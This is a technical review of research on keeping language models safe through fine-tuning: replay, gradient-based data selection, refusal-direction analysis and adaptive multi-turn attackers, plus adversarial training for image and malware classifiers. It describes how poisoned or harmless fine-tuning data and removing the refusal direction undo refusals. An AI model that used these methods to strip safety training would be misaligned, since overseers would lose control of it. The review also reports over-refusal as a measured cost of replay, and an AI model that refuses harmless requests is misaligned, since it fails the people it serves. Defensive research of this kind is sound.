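Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, study the case where a company fine-tunes its model on data customers upload, so it controls the training but not the data. They first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review sentiment, or Python code. In the poisoned version, harmful examples replaced 10% of the customer's data.

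All training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives attack success rates and task accuracy as percentages, with results for harmless data before the arrow and results for poisoned data after it.

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: accuracy | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
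|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 → 76.7 | 24.8 → 22.4 | 6.2 → 78.3 | 95.4 → 94.5 | 46.4 → 86.9 | 20.7 → 20.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 → 2.3 | 22.0 → 20.8 | 0.7 → 5.9 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 0.5 → 1.7 | 18.9 → 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 → 16.6 | 22.6 → 20.6 | 1.6 → 15.0 | 95.4 → 94.6 | 0.4 → 6.8 | 20.7 → 17.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 → 2.7 | 20.4 → 20.4 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 94.5 → 94.5 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 18.9 → 18.3 |
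| EWC | 44.8 → – | 23.8 → – | 1.6 → – | 92.2 → – | 8.7 → – | 8.5 → – |

The added harm from poisoned data depends on the task. With plain fine-tuning, harmless mathematics data caused most of the damage by itself, and poisoning added only 11 percentage points. Harmless film reviews left the rate at 6%, but poisoning them raised it to 78%. A company that tested only harmless reviews would badly underestimate the danger from a malicious customer.

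For Learning without Forgetting, all three attack success rates and two of the three accuracies are identical for harmless and poisoned data, which suggests a copying error. When the poisoned share of the mathematics data was increased to 20%, this method's attack success rate rose to 55.6%. The rate for dark experience replay stayed at 3.5%, and reached only 4.8% with 30% poisoned data.

Two other methods did well. Refresh Learning, which alternates brief unlearning with replay, had the lowest rates on harmless data but lost eight points of accuracy on sentiment. Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data, was safer than dark experience replay on poisoned mathematics and code but less accurate on both. Alssum and colleagues prefer dark experience replay for its balance of safety and accuracy.

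### Why dark experience replay worked

Dark experience replay stores harmful requests together with z, the logits that the safety-trained model produced for their refusals. During fine-tuning it minimises

customer loss + λ · E[ ‖f(x) − z‖² ],

where f(x) is the current model's logits for a stored example. If the model starts to drift towards compliance, this penalty grows and pulls it back. A-GEM only blocks the part of an update that would raise the average loss on stored examples, so it does little to repair damage that has already occurred. Poisoned data conflict with the stored refusals directly, which probably explains why A-GEM did much worse on them. Learning without Forgetting compares the old and new models only on the customer's data, and harmless data contain no harmful requests to compare.

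Alssum and colleagues found that small memories worked nearly as well as large ones. On mathematics, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. Dark experience replay also lowered the rate on two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. Lisa lowered it further on Gemma-2B, to 0.6%, but its accuracy was only 21.0%, compared with 32.6% for dark experience replay. Alssum and colleagues do not state whether the data in this comparison were poisoned.

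Replay increases over-refusal. After poisoned fine-tuning, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that adding too much safety data makes models reject harmless questions.

### Three tasks in six orders

Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once after its safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders.

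Plain fine-tuning weakened safety in every order. Mistral's attack success rate was 52.1% before fine-tuning and averaged 68.7% afterwards, while Llama's started at 5.8% and ended at an average of 33.5%. The final rate depended heavily on which task came last. On Llama, it averaged 22% when the last task was code, 31% when it was summaries and 48% when it was science questions, and the tasks ranked in the same order on Mistral. When science questions came first, they raised Llama's rate only to 10%, so the damage from a task depends on the earlier fine-tuning.

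Safety did not always decline steadily. In one task order on Mistral, the rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task. Safety also declined when the models were trained only on code, with three successive batches raising the rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

With replay of both refusals and logits, the final rate stayed between 6% and 9% on Mistral and at or below about 2% on Llama, regardless of order. Most orders were run only once, but the rate varied across repeated runs of one order by much less than the gap between plain fine-tuning and replay.

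### Replaying answers or replaying logits

Dark experience replay in its extended form uses two training signals. One is ordinary training on the stored answers, and the other is matching the original model's logits. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched them on separately, with the loss

L = task loss + β · loss on stored answers + α · squared distance from stored logits,

where α and β are each 0 or 1. The memory always held 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows percentages after the third task, averaged over three orders. Over-refusal is measured on an especially difficult set of harmless requests.

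| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers only | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Stored logits only | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching logits mostly preserves the original model's behaviour, good or bad. Mistral initially complied with about half of the harmful requests and continued to do so. The same effect helps explain the result from Alssum and colleagues, whose stored logits came from a model that had just received safety training. Dark experience replay can work well if the original model is safe, but it will not make an unsafe model much safer.

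Training on stored answers (replay) does more than prevent forgetting. It brought Mistral's attack success rate far below where it started, so it must have taught the model to refuse more. Mistral also refused many more harmless requests. On Llama, the increase in over-refusal looks small because the rate started at 72%, but on an easier set of harmless requests it rose from 5% to 25%. This problem was not visible in the scores on the three tasks, which were similar with and without replay.

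Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that, in two task orders on Mistral, reducing the share of harmful requests in the replay memory from 70% to 50% lowered over-refusal by 11 and 15 points but raised the attack success rate by 5.5 and 1.2 points. They did not vary the size of the memory, so the evidence on the amount of replay comes from Alssum and colleagues' experiments with a single round of fine-tuning.

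### The refusal direction

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control much of its refusal behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated this direction, r, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They measured how far r rotated during training. They then removed it from every activation x by replacing x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and counted how many refusals disappeared.

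How far the direction rotated during fine-tuning did not predict how safe the model was. On Mistral, the final direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.74 after plain fine-tuning and 0.72 after replay of stored answers, but the attack success rate was 70% after plain fine-tuning and 1% after replay. Matching logits kept the similarity at 0.98, but the attack success rate was 47%.

On Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after logit matching but only 6% after training on stored answers. The model trained on stored answers still refused harmful requests but no longer relied on that direction. The study examined only one layer per model, so the refusals might depend on another direction or another layer. A company that monitored only the original refusal direction could therefore raise false alarms about a safe model or miss an unsafe one.

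### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Replay requires safety data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead try to leave out the customer examples that do the most damage. For each example they calculate

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖,

the size of the gradient it would produce. From each batch, the method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median. By default it keeps a fifth of the batch.

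In a collection of general instructions, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with gradients near the median. Many were classification or short factual questions. Chat models tend to give longer answers, so a short target answer produces a large error. Bach and colleagues suggest that correcting this error undoes some of the safety training and moves the model back towards its pretrained state. Consistent with this, the outputs of models trained on these examples were slightly closer to the pretrained model's and further from the safety-trained model's.

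Three models were each trained on unpoisoned data for general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four stages. O-LoRA is a continual-learning method that restricts each task's updates to directions that earlier tasks did not use.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
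|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Random selection is the fairest comparison because training on fewer examples also changes the model less. Choosing examples with gradients near the median cut the rate by a further 6 to 21 points. Average task scores were about the same as with all the data on Llama and higher on the two Qwen models. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those near the median. The method increases computation by 51%.

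The explanation is less certain than the benefit. Bach and colleagues also tried clipping, which shrinks large gradients, but it barely helped on Qwen2.5. They conclude that the examples themselves are harmful, not just the size of their gradients. But their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels much of the effect of clipping. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on film-review sentiment, also a short-answer task, did far less damage than training on mathematics, which has long answers.

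Filtering fine-tuning data does not eliminate the danger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected harmless examples by gradient direction rather than size, choosing those whose gradients pointed least towards harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on 100 of these examples still produced attack success rates of 53% to 71%.

### Does the model forget what is harmful?

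A rise in the attack success rate counts as forgetting in the sense used here, because performance on an earlier task has fallen. The model may have lost its knowledge of what is harmful, or it may still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will usually refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" will usually comply. If so, fine-tuning could undo the safety training by changing only those first few tokens.

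The two accounts predict different things about a model's internal activations. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear probes on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction, the probes should have stopped working.

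At the last token of the request, the probes kept 97% to 113% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median separation fell to 38% of its original value in models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in the others. Within a model, the requests it went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. This supports the view that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and that fine-tuning mainly changes how it begins its answer.

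The evidence is weaker for requests from other sources, where the probes were less accurate to begin with and kept 84% of their separation at the end of the request. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so knowledge of harm could still fade over a longer sequence.

Recovery experiments support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In one of Guo, Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 85.7%, and training on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, but an apology would make almost any language model more likely to refuse. The quick recovery would be stronger evidence if a model without safety training needed many more than ten examples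 to reach the same rate.

Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model just before the answer began restored 97% of the preference for refusing. A large effect was inevitable, because a model chooses its next token directly from that activation.

Fine-tuning that weakens safety can also cause more general forgetting. In the test with 100 harmless examples, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. With 5,000 examples, it fell to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Safety loss after heavy fine-tuning may therefore involve loss of knowledge as well as a change in how the model's responses begin.

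The effect of poisoned data on safety needs a separate explanation, because these data teach the model to comply with harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples were enough to shift the activations linked to refusal, and argues that ordinary forgetting does not fully explain the damage. Cao and colleagues used only harmless data, so their experiments do not show that knowledge of harm survives poisoning as well as it survives harmless fine-tuning.

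Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged training programme made the suppression of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strong at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can still recognise harm deep into an answer, most clearly when the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted again. Deeper safety training made models more resistant to attacks that supply the first words of an answer, but this does not establish whether it also survives a sequence of fine-tunes.

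### Longer sequences and larger models

The longest sequence in 2026 work appears to be five tasks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (*SafeAnchor*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science. With plain fine-tuning, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 over the five tasks. With their method, which keeps updates away from weight directions important for safety and replays safety data when refusals decline, the score ended at 81.6.

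This score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias, so it is not an attack success rate and does not show how much of the decline came from reduced refusal. The starting value of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect scores on the other two parts, it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%, while Bach and colleagues' newer models scored 38% to 50% on the same benchmark after fine-tuning. The scoring methods may differ.

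Task order barely mattered in this study. Plain fine-tuning ended between 40.5 and 44.9 across six orders of the first three domains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that order mattered much more, but their tasks were less alike, and they compared the orders by attack success rate, which counts only harmful answers.

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters. After one fine-tune on instruction data, Cao and colleagues found attack success rates of 13% to 22% for Qwen3-32B and 23% to 34% for Qwen3-8B. The larger model had lower rates, but two sizes from one family do not establish a trend, and rates for the 14-billion-parameter version ranged from 10% or less to 36%.

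Experiments on small open models can show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal, but not how often this happens in current frontier models, which are much larger and have had different safety training. Cao and colleagues did not test fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and their claims about behaviour exclude models that reason before answering. These experiments measure the model alone, whereas a commercial service can screen customers' data, test a model before releasing it and filter its answers. A company would have to measure attack success and over-refusal before and after each fine-tune, with both harmless and poisoned data, to learn how its own model responds.

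## Defences when attacks and data both change

A deployed learner can face new data and new attacks at the same time, but most experiments change only one. The simplest experiments keep the data fixed and change the type of attack. In others, the attacker reacts to each model update, or the data drift while attacks continue.

### New attacks on the same data

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. If a new attack appears, the owner can fine-tune the model on it, but this does nothing to preserve robustness to the old attack. The model can lose that robustness in the same way that it can forget an earlier task.

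*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) was the first paper to treat a series of attacks as a continual-learning problem. In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD and then against FGSM, a related one-step attack. It ended with 60.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 17.1% under PGD. Training on both attacks together gave 49.8% under FGSM and 42.6% under PGD. Forgetting was milder when the weaker attack came first. There is little reason to retrain a model on FGSM if it already resists PGD, so the experiment demonstrates forgetting better than it represents a realistic sequence of attacks.

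Their method, AIR, stores no examples of old attacks. It makes substitutes from images perturbed by the new attack, either by adding noise and random crops, rotations and erasures, or by blending two images. The current model learns to match the previous model's outputs on these substitutes. A further penalty keeps its outputs on the attacked images close to those on the altered copies. With AIR, the network in the same experiment reached 52.3% under FGSM and 43.0% under PGD, slightly better than training on both attacks together. EWC kept only 24.4% under PGD.

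Krukowski and colleagues point out that the AIR experiments cover only two or three attacks in a row. A later method, in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025), uses several specialised sub-networks and a router that chooses among them.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers an owner who trains a model against one known attack, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever researchers discover another. The owner keeps all the training images and can regenerate old attacks, which makes the problem easier than ordinary continual learning. The main constraint is how quickly the owner can respond.

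The method rests on how far an attack can move a network's logits. Let h(x) be the logits for an image x, and let x₁ and x₂ be the versions of x that two attacks produce. If the loss changes by at most M₁ for each unit of distance between logits, the triangle inequality gives

loss(x₁) − loss(x₂) ≤ M₁ ( ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖ ).

Averaging over n sampled images gives a bound on the difference between the expected losses L₁ and L₂ under the two attacks:

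L₁ − L₂ ≤ (M₁/n) Σᵢ ( d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ) ) + D.

Here d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the largest distances that the first and second attacks can move the logits of x. The term D = M₂√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)) allows for sampling error, where M₂ is the largest possible loss. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. With n = 10,000 images, M₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014.

If neither attack can move the logits far, a model that resists one must resist the other almost equally well. But the bound limits only the gap between the two losses. A network that gives every image the same logits has no gap and is useless. Dai and colleagues therefore add the distance as a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss:

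adversarial loss + λ · average of d(x).

Before a new attack appears, the owner can compute d only for the known attack, which is one of the two terms summed in the bound. Experiments are needed to test whether the penalty also limits the effect of unseen attacks.

### Four attacks in sequence

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the first attack limits the total change to an image, the second warps the image slightly, the third changes each colour value by up to 8/255, and the fourth shifts the colours. Dai and colleagues measure both average accuracy over the four attacks and union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under all four.

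The penalty helped before the model had trained on any new attack. After training on the first attack alone, accuracy under warping was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it, and union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3% with it and 1.2% without. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled training time to 17 hours.

Dai and colleagues then compared three ways to fine-tune. The owner can train on the newest attack only, sample one known attack for each batch, or compute every known attack and train on the worst one for each image. The table shows results after the fourth attack, with accuracy in per cent. The last column is the total for the initial training and all three updates.

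| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under attack | Union accuracy | Hours for the last update | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41 | 42.26 | 2.49 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45 | 46.01 | 19.20 | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| Sampled attacks | 86.64 | 54.41 | 29.44 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Sampled attacks, with penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
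| Worst attack per image | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| From scratch, sampled attacks | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.2 | – |
| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.6 | – |
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.1 | – |

The penalty slows forgetting but does not prevent it. When the model trained only on the newest attack, its accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 3.9% over the next two updates. With the penalty, it fell from 61.5% to 25.8%. Regenerating old attacks helped more than the penalty did.

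Fine-tuning on sampled attacks with the penalty gave the best average accuracy in the table, four points above the best model trained from scratch. The most compute-intensive training from scratch had the best union accuracy, 1.4 points above fine-tuning on the worst attack per image and 2.5 points above sampled attacks with the penalty. Fine-tuning's clearest advantage is speed, since the owner can respond to the fourth attack in 3.4 hours instead of the 13 to 61 needed to train from scratch. Training from scratch beat fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

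The penalty itself contributes less than a comparison with retraining suggests. Fine-tuning on the worst attack for each image, without the penalty, took the same total time and reached slightly higher union accuracy. The penalised model had better clean accuracy and its last update took less than half as long, but its initial training took twice as long.

Training against one attack can also reduce robustness to another that the owner has not yet discovered. When the penalised model with sampled attacks learned to resist warping, its accuracy under the per-pixel attack dropped from 34.0% to 15.4%. The next update, which included the per-pixel attack, raised that accuracy to 36.6%.

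Dai and colleagues also tried a less computationally demanding penalty, which measures how far random noise moves the logits. When used in initial training, it improved robustness to unseen attacks, but in fine-tuning it often lowered union accuracy. Even the best initial model in this comparison correctly classified only 8.4% of images under all 12 attacks, so an owner who knows one attack still has little protection against the worst of many unknown ones.

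### An attacker that adapts to the learner

The four attacks above recompute their perturbations for each model, but their order is fixed in advance. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) instead uses an attacker that adapts as the learner improves. In each scenario, the learner, a language model called Qwen3-8B, receives a set of rules, and a second model plays a user who tries to make it break them over several turns of conversation. This attacker cut a fixed model's compliance with the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%.

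CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", updates the model while it is in use. It stores recent conversations in a replay memory, each with a score for whether the model kept to the rules, and uses them to train a LoRA adapter. Fallah and colleagues divide 100 scenarios into five groups of 20 and test the model on all five groups after training on each one.

The table compares three reinforcement-learning methods with in-context learning, which puts earlier examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from numerical scores, while SDPO also uses feedback in words. Success is how often the model obeyed its rules, as a percentage.

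| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

Continual training with SDPO more than recovered the performance the fixed model had lost to the attacker. The model also did well on groups it had not yet trained on, so it had not simply memorised answers to particular scenarios. In-context learning ended slightly below the fixed model.

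SDPO also retained most of what it had learned about earlier scenarios, losing only 4.2 points from its best results. This test is fairly easy, because all five groups are random samples from one category of rules, and training on later groups probably also trains the skills that earlier ones need. The forgetting measure is also calculated by scenario, not by attacker version, so it does not show whether the model still resists tactics that the attacker has abandoned, which a real opponent could try again.

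With REINFORCE++, results improved as the system kept conversations in memory longer, up to 25 weight updates, but training became unstable at 50. A stored conversation shows what an older version of the model did, so it becomes a poorer guide to what the current version should change, whereas a stored photograph of a cat remains a correct example however much the classifier changes.

Every scenario in this experiment includes an attack, so the results do not show how the model adapts to natural shift. They also do not show whether it became less helpful in ordinary conversations. That would be worth testing because dark experience replay, which preserved safety through fine-tuning, also made models refuse more harmless requests.

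### Drift and evasion together

Malware detectors face both problems at once, because new families of malware appear every month and attackers alter individual programs to avoid detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, from April 2026, tests a detector called AdvDA under both. The drift is not purely natural in the sense used here, because some of the new malware may have been designed to evade detectors, but nobody designed it to evade AdvDA specifically. In each of the five test months, 35% to 50% of the families had been absent the month before.

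Each month, AdvDA trains on labelled programs from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled programs from the current month, then classifies the next month's programs. One part of the network learns to distinguish old programs from new ones by their features, while the rest learns features that make the two indistinguishable. If the two become indistinguishable, a classifier that works on the old programs should also work on the new ones. The word "adversarial" in the method's full name, adversarial domain adaptation, refers to the opposing goals of these two parts, not to an attacker.

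The study adds two attackers. The white-box attacker uses PGD to make small changes to the detector's numerical input, and the changed input might not correspond to any working program. The black-box attacker sees only the detector's score and changes the program itself without affecting what it does.

The researchers defended the detector by fine-tuning it on attacked samples. They attacked the recent samples in every version and the older ones in some. The table gives averages over the five months, as percentages except in the last column. The white-box defences in the table used a limit of 2/255 in training.

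| Samples attacked in training | White-box success, limit 2/255 | White-box success, limit 8/255 | Black-box success | Unaltered malware detected | Training hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| White-box, recent only | 28.6 | 99.9 | 15.0 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| White-box, older and recent | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| Black-box, recent only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
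| Black-box, older and recent | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Robustness learned on older samples carried over to newer ones under white-box attack. Adding attacked older samples to the training data cut the attacker's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2% and lowered detection of unaltered malware by about two points. Under black-box attack, the same step cut the success rate by only two points, less than it varied from month to month, and lowered detection of unaltered malware by 39 points. The paper suggests that PGD perturbations are similar across programs, whereas changes to a program's structure are specific to that program.

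The transfer is less certain than this comparison implies, because every defence also trained on attacked recent samples. The results show that attacked older samples add robustness to what the model learns from recent ones. Attacking only the older samples during training would show how much robustness transfers on its own.

Training against the black-box attack left the detector completely open to the white-box attack, and training against the white-box attack barely changed the black-box attack's success rate. A larger version of the attack used in training also overcame most of the protection. Training with the larger limit of 8/255 lowered the success rate of attacks of that size to 12.1%, but the detector then found only 57.5% of unaltered malware. The paper suggests running two detectors and raising an alarm if either finds malware, but it does not test this, and the combination could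 raise more false alarms.

The study measures attack success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector had identified correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it limits the tests to the easiest cases and leaves as few as 54 programs in one of them. The study also never tests an updated detector on data from earlier months, so it measures adaptation to drift but not forgetting.

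### From attacks to natural shift in fixed models

One method could handle both kinds of shift if robustness to one brought robustness to the other. The best-known evidence that it does not is in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), for which Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under 213 conditions. None of the models was learning continually.

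They first separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses far more. Taori and colleagues use ordinary models to predict accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on the new set − accuracy predicted from the standard set.

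Their natural shifts use only unmodified photographs, such as a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. They call blur, fog and noise "synthetic" when software adds them, whereas this report counts such corruptions as natural shift. Effective robustness on the new test set correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruption and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Continual learning studies usually test natural shift on artificially corrupted images, so their scores are weak evidence of how models perform on new photographs.

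There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of similar video frames, but they were less accurate on those frames than comparable ordinary models. One adversarially trained model gained in both effective robustness and accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help.

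Later work explains why the effect can go either way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not everywhere. For example, a classifier may recognise water birds partly by the water behind them. If small perturbations disrupt the bird's features more easily than the background, adversarial training makes the model rely more on the background, and it misclassifies a water bird photographed on land. When the perturbation is limited by how much it can change each pixel, they find this effect only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the real one.

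In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse linear classifiers on artificial data with one real and one spurious feature. They find that training on perturbations with a per-feature limit can reduce the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, rather than increase it, when that feature is only moderately correlated with the label. The benefit persists under strong correlation if the real feature is easier to learn.

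Results on real data are also mixed. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. By contrast, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped models trained on recordings of individual birds classify general recordings of a habitat.

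Robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shift can also change differently while a model learns. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked pretrained vision transformers through fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy under a weak PGD attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Accuracy on new visual styles stayed close to ordinary accuracy throughout. However, the study measured the two kinds of robustness on different datasets, and each model learned only one new task.

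### Features that reduce forgetting

Some researchers have asked whether ideas from adversarial robustness can reduce forgetting itself. Earlier work had divided the features that a classifier uses into robust ones, which small perturbations cannot easily change, and non-robust ones. Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023), in *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied a similar idea to class-incremental CIFAR-10. They trained a replay learner with 1,000 stored images as an "oracle". For each training image x they then searched for a new image z that minimised

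‖g(z) − g(x)‖²,

where g is the oracle's output. The new images keep the features the oracle uses and lose much of the rest. Other learners then trained on these images in place of the originals.

Over five tasks, final accuracy rose from 62.2% to 78.3% for replay, from 65.7% to 81.7% for dynamically expandable representation, and from 20.1% to 28.3% for EWC. Khan and colleagues use "robust" to mean useful across tasks. The oracle had no adversarial training and they tested no attacks, so these gains are not evidence that adversarial robustness reduces forgetting.

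The new images may also have passed on what the oracle had learned from its replay memory. EWC, which normally has no access to old data, would then have benefited indirectly from replay. Images made with a different oracle, such as one without replay, would help test this. The paper also reports only average accuracy, so some of the gain may come from better learning of each task rather than less forgetting.

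### Perturbations that align tasks

AdvCL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses adversarial perturbations both to reduce forgetting in a language model and to resist attacks. It adds small perturbations to E(x), the vectors that represent the words of a text x, and trains a LoRA adapter on the result. It also keeps a prototype for each task, which is a running average of h over that task's texts, where h is the average of the model's last-layer features. S denotes the cosine similarity between two sets of features.

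- **Intra-Smooth** is ordinary adversarial training on the current task, applied to E(x) + Δ, where the perturbation Δ must satisfy ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Proto-Clip** stops the features of the current task from collecting too tightly around their own prototype c. It adds a penalty based on max(0, S(h, c) − 0.8), which is zero until the similarity exceeds 0.8.
- **Inter-Align** looks for the Δ that moves the features of a current text closest to the previous task's prototype. It then trains the model to give the correct answer for the current task from that position.

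Inter-Align uses perturbations to increase similarity to an old task, rather than to raise the loss as an attack does. This is meant to bring the representations of successive tasks closer together, so that learning a new task disturbs the old one less. The measured effect on the representations is small. The distance between the average features of successive tasks shrank by 4.35%, and the average distance between individual examples shrank by 0.61%.

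The table gives results after six tasks. The score averages accuracy on four classification tasks and word overlap on two writing tasks. The attacked results average five conditions: FGSM, two versions of PGD, random noise, and typos with synonyms.

| Training | Clean score | Clean forgetting | Score under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 55.21 | 3.42 | 37.47 | 8.78 |
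| + Intra-Smooth | 55.90 | 2.70 | 43.23 | 4.04 |
| + Proto-Clip | 55.29 | 3.38 | 36.24 | 9.76 |
| + Inter-Align | 55.36 | 2.20 | 39.33 | 5.14 |
| + all three (AdvCL) | 56.64 | 1.50 | 44.22 | 2.76 |
| Replay | 55.61 | 1.70 | 40.85 | 3.89 |
| Replay + Intra-Smooth | 57.89 | 1.30 | 45.75 | 2.61 |

AdvCL improved both clean and attacked results, so the two do not always conflict. Intra-Smooth alone provided 5.8 of the 6.8 points that AdvCL gained under attack. Intra-Smooth combined with replay of 2% of each earlier task's data outperformed AdvCL on all four measures, so ordinary adversarial training with a little replay may be enough here. AdvCL has the advantage of storing no old examples, but it needs about 37.5% more computation than plain sequential training.

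The evidence for aligning tasks is weaker. In a second task order, Inter-Align alone increased clean forgetting from 3.70 to 3.97 points and forgetting under PGD from 8.47 to 11.07. In the same order, all three modules together still lowered forgetting under PGD to 1.15 points.

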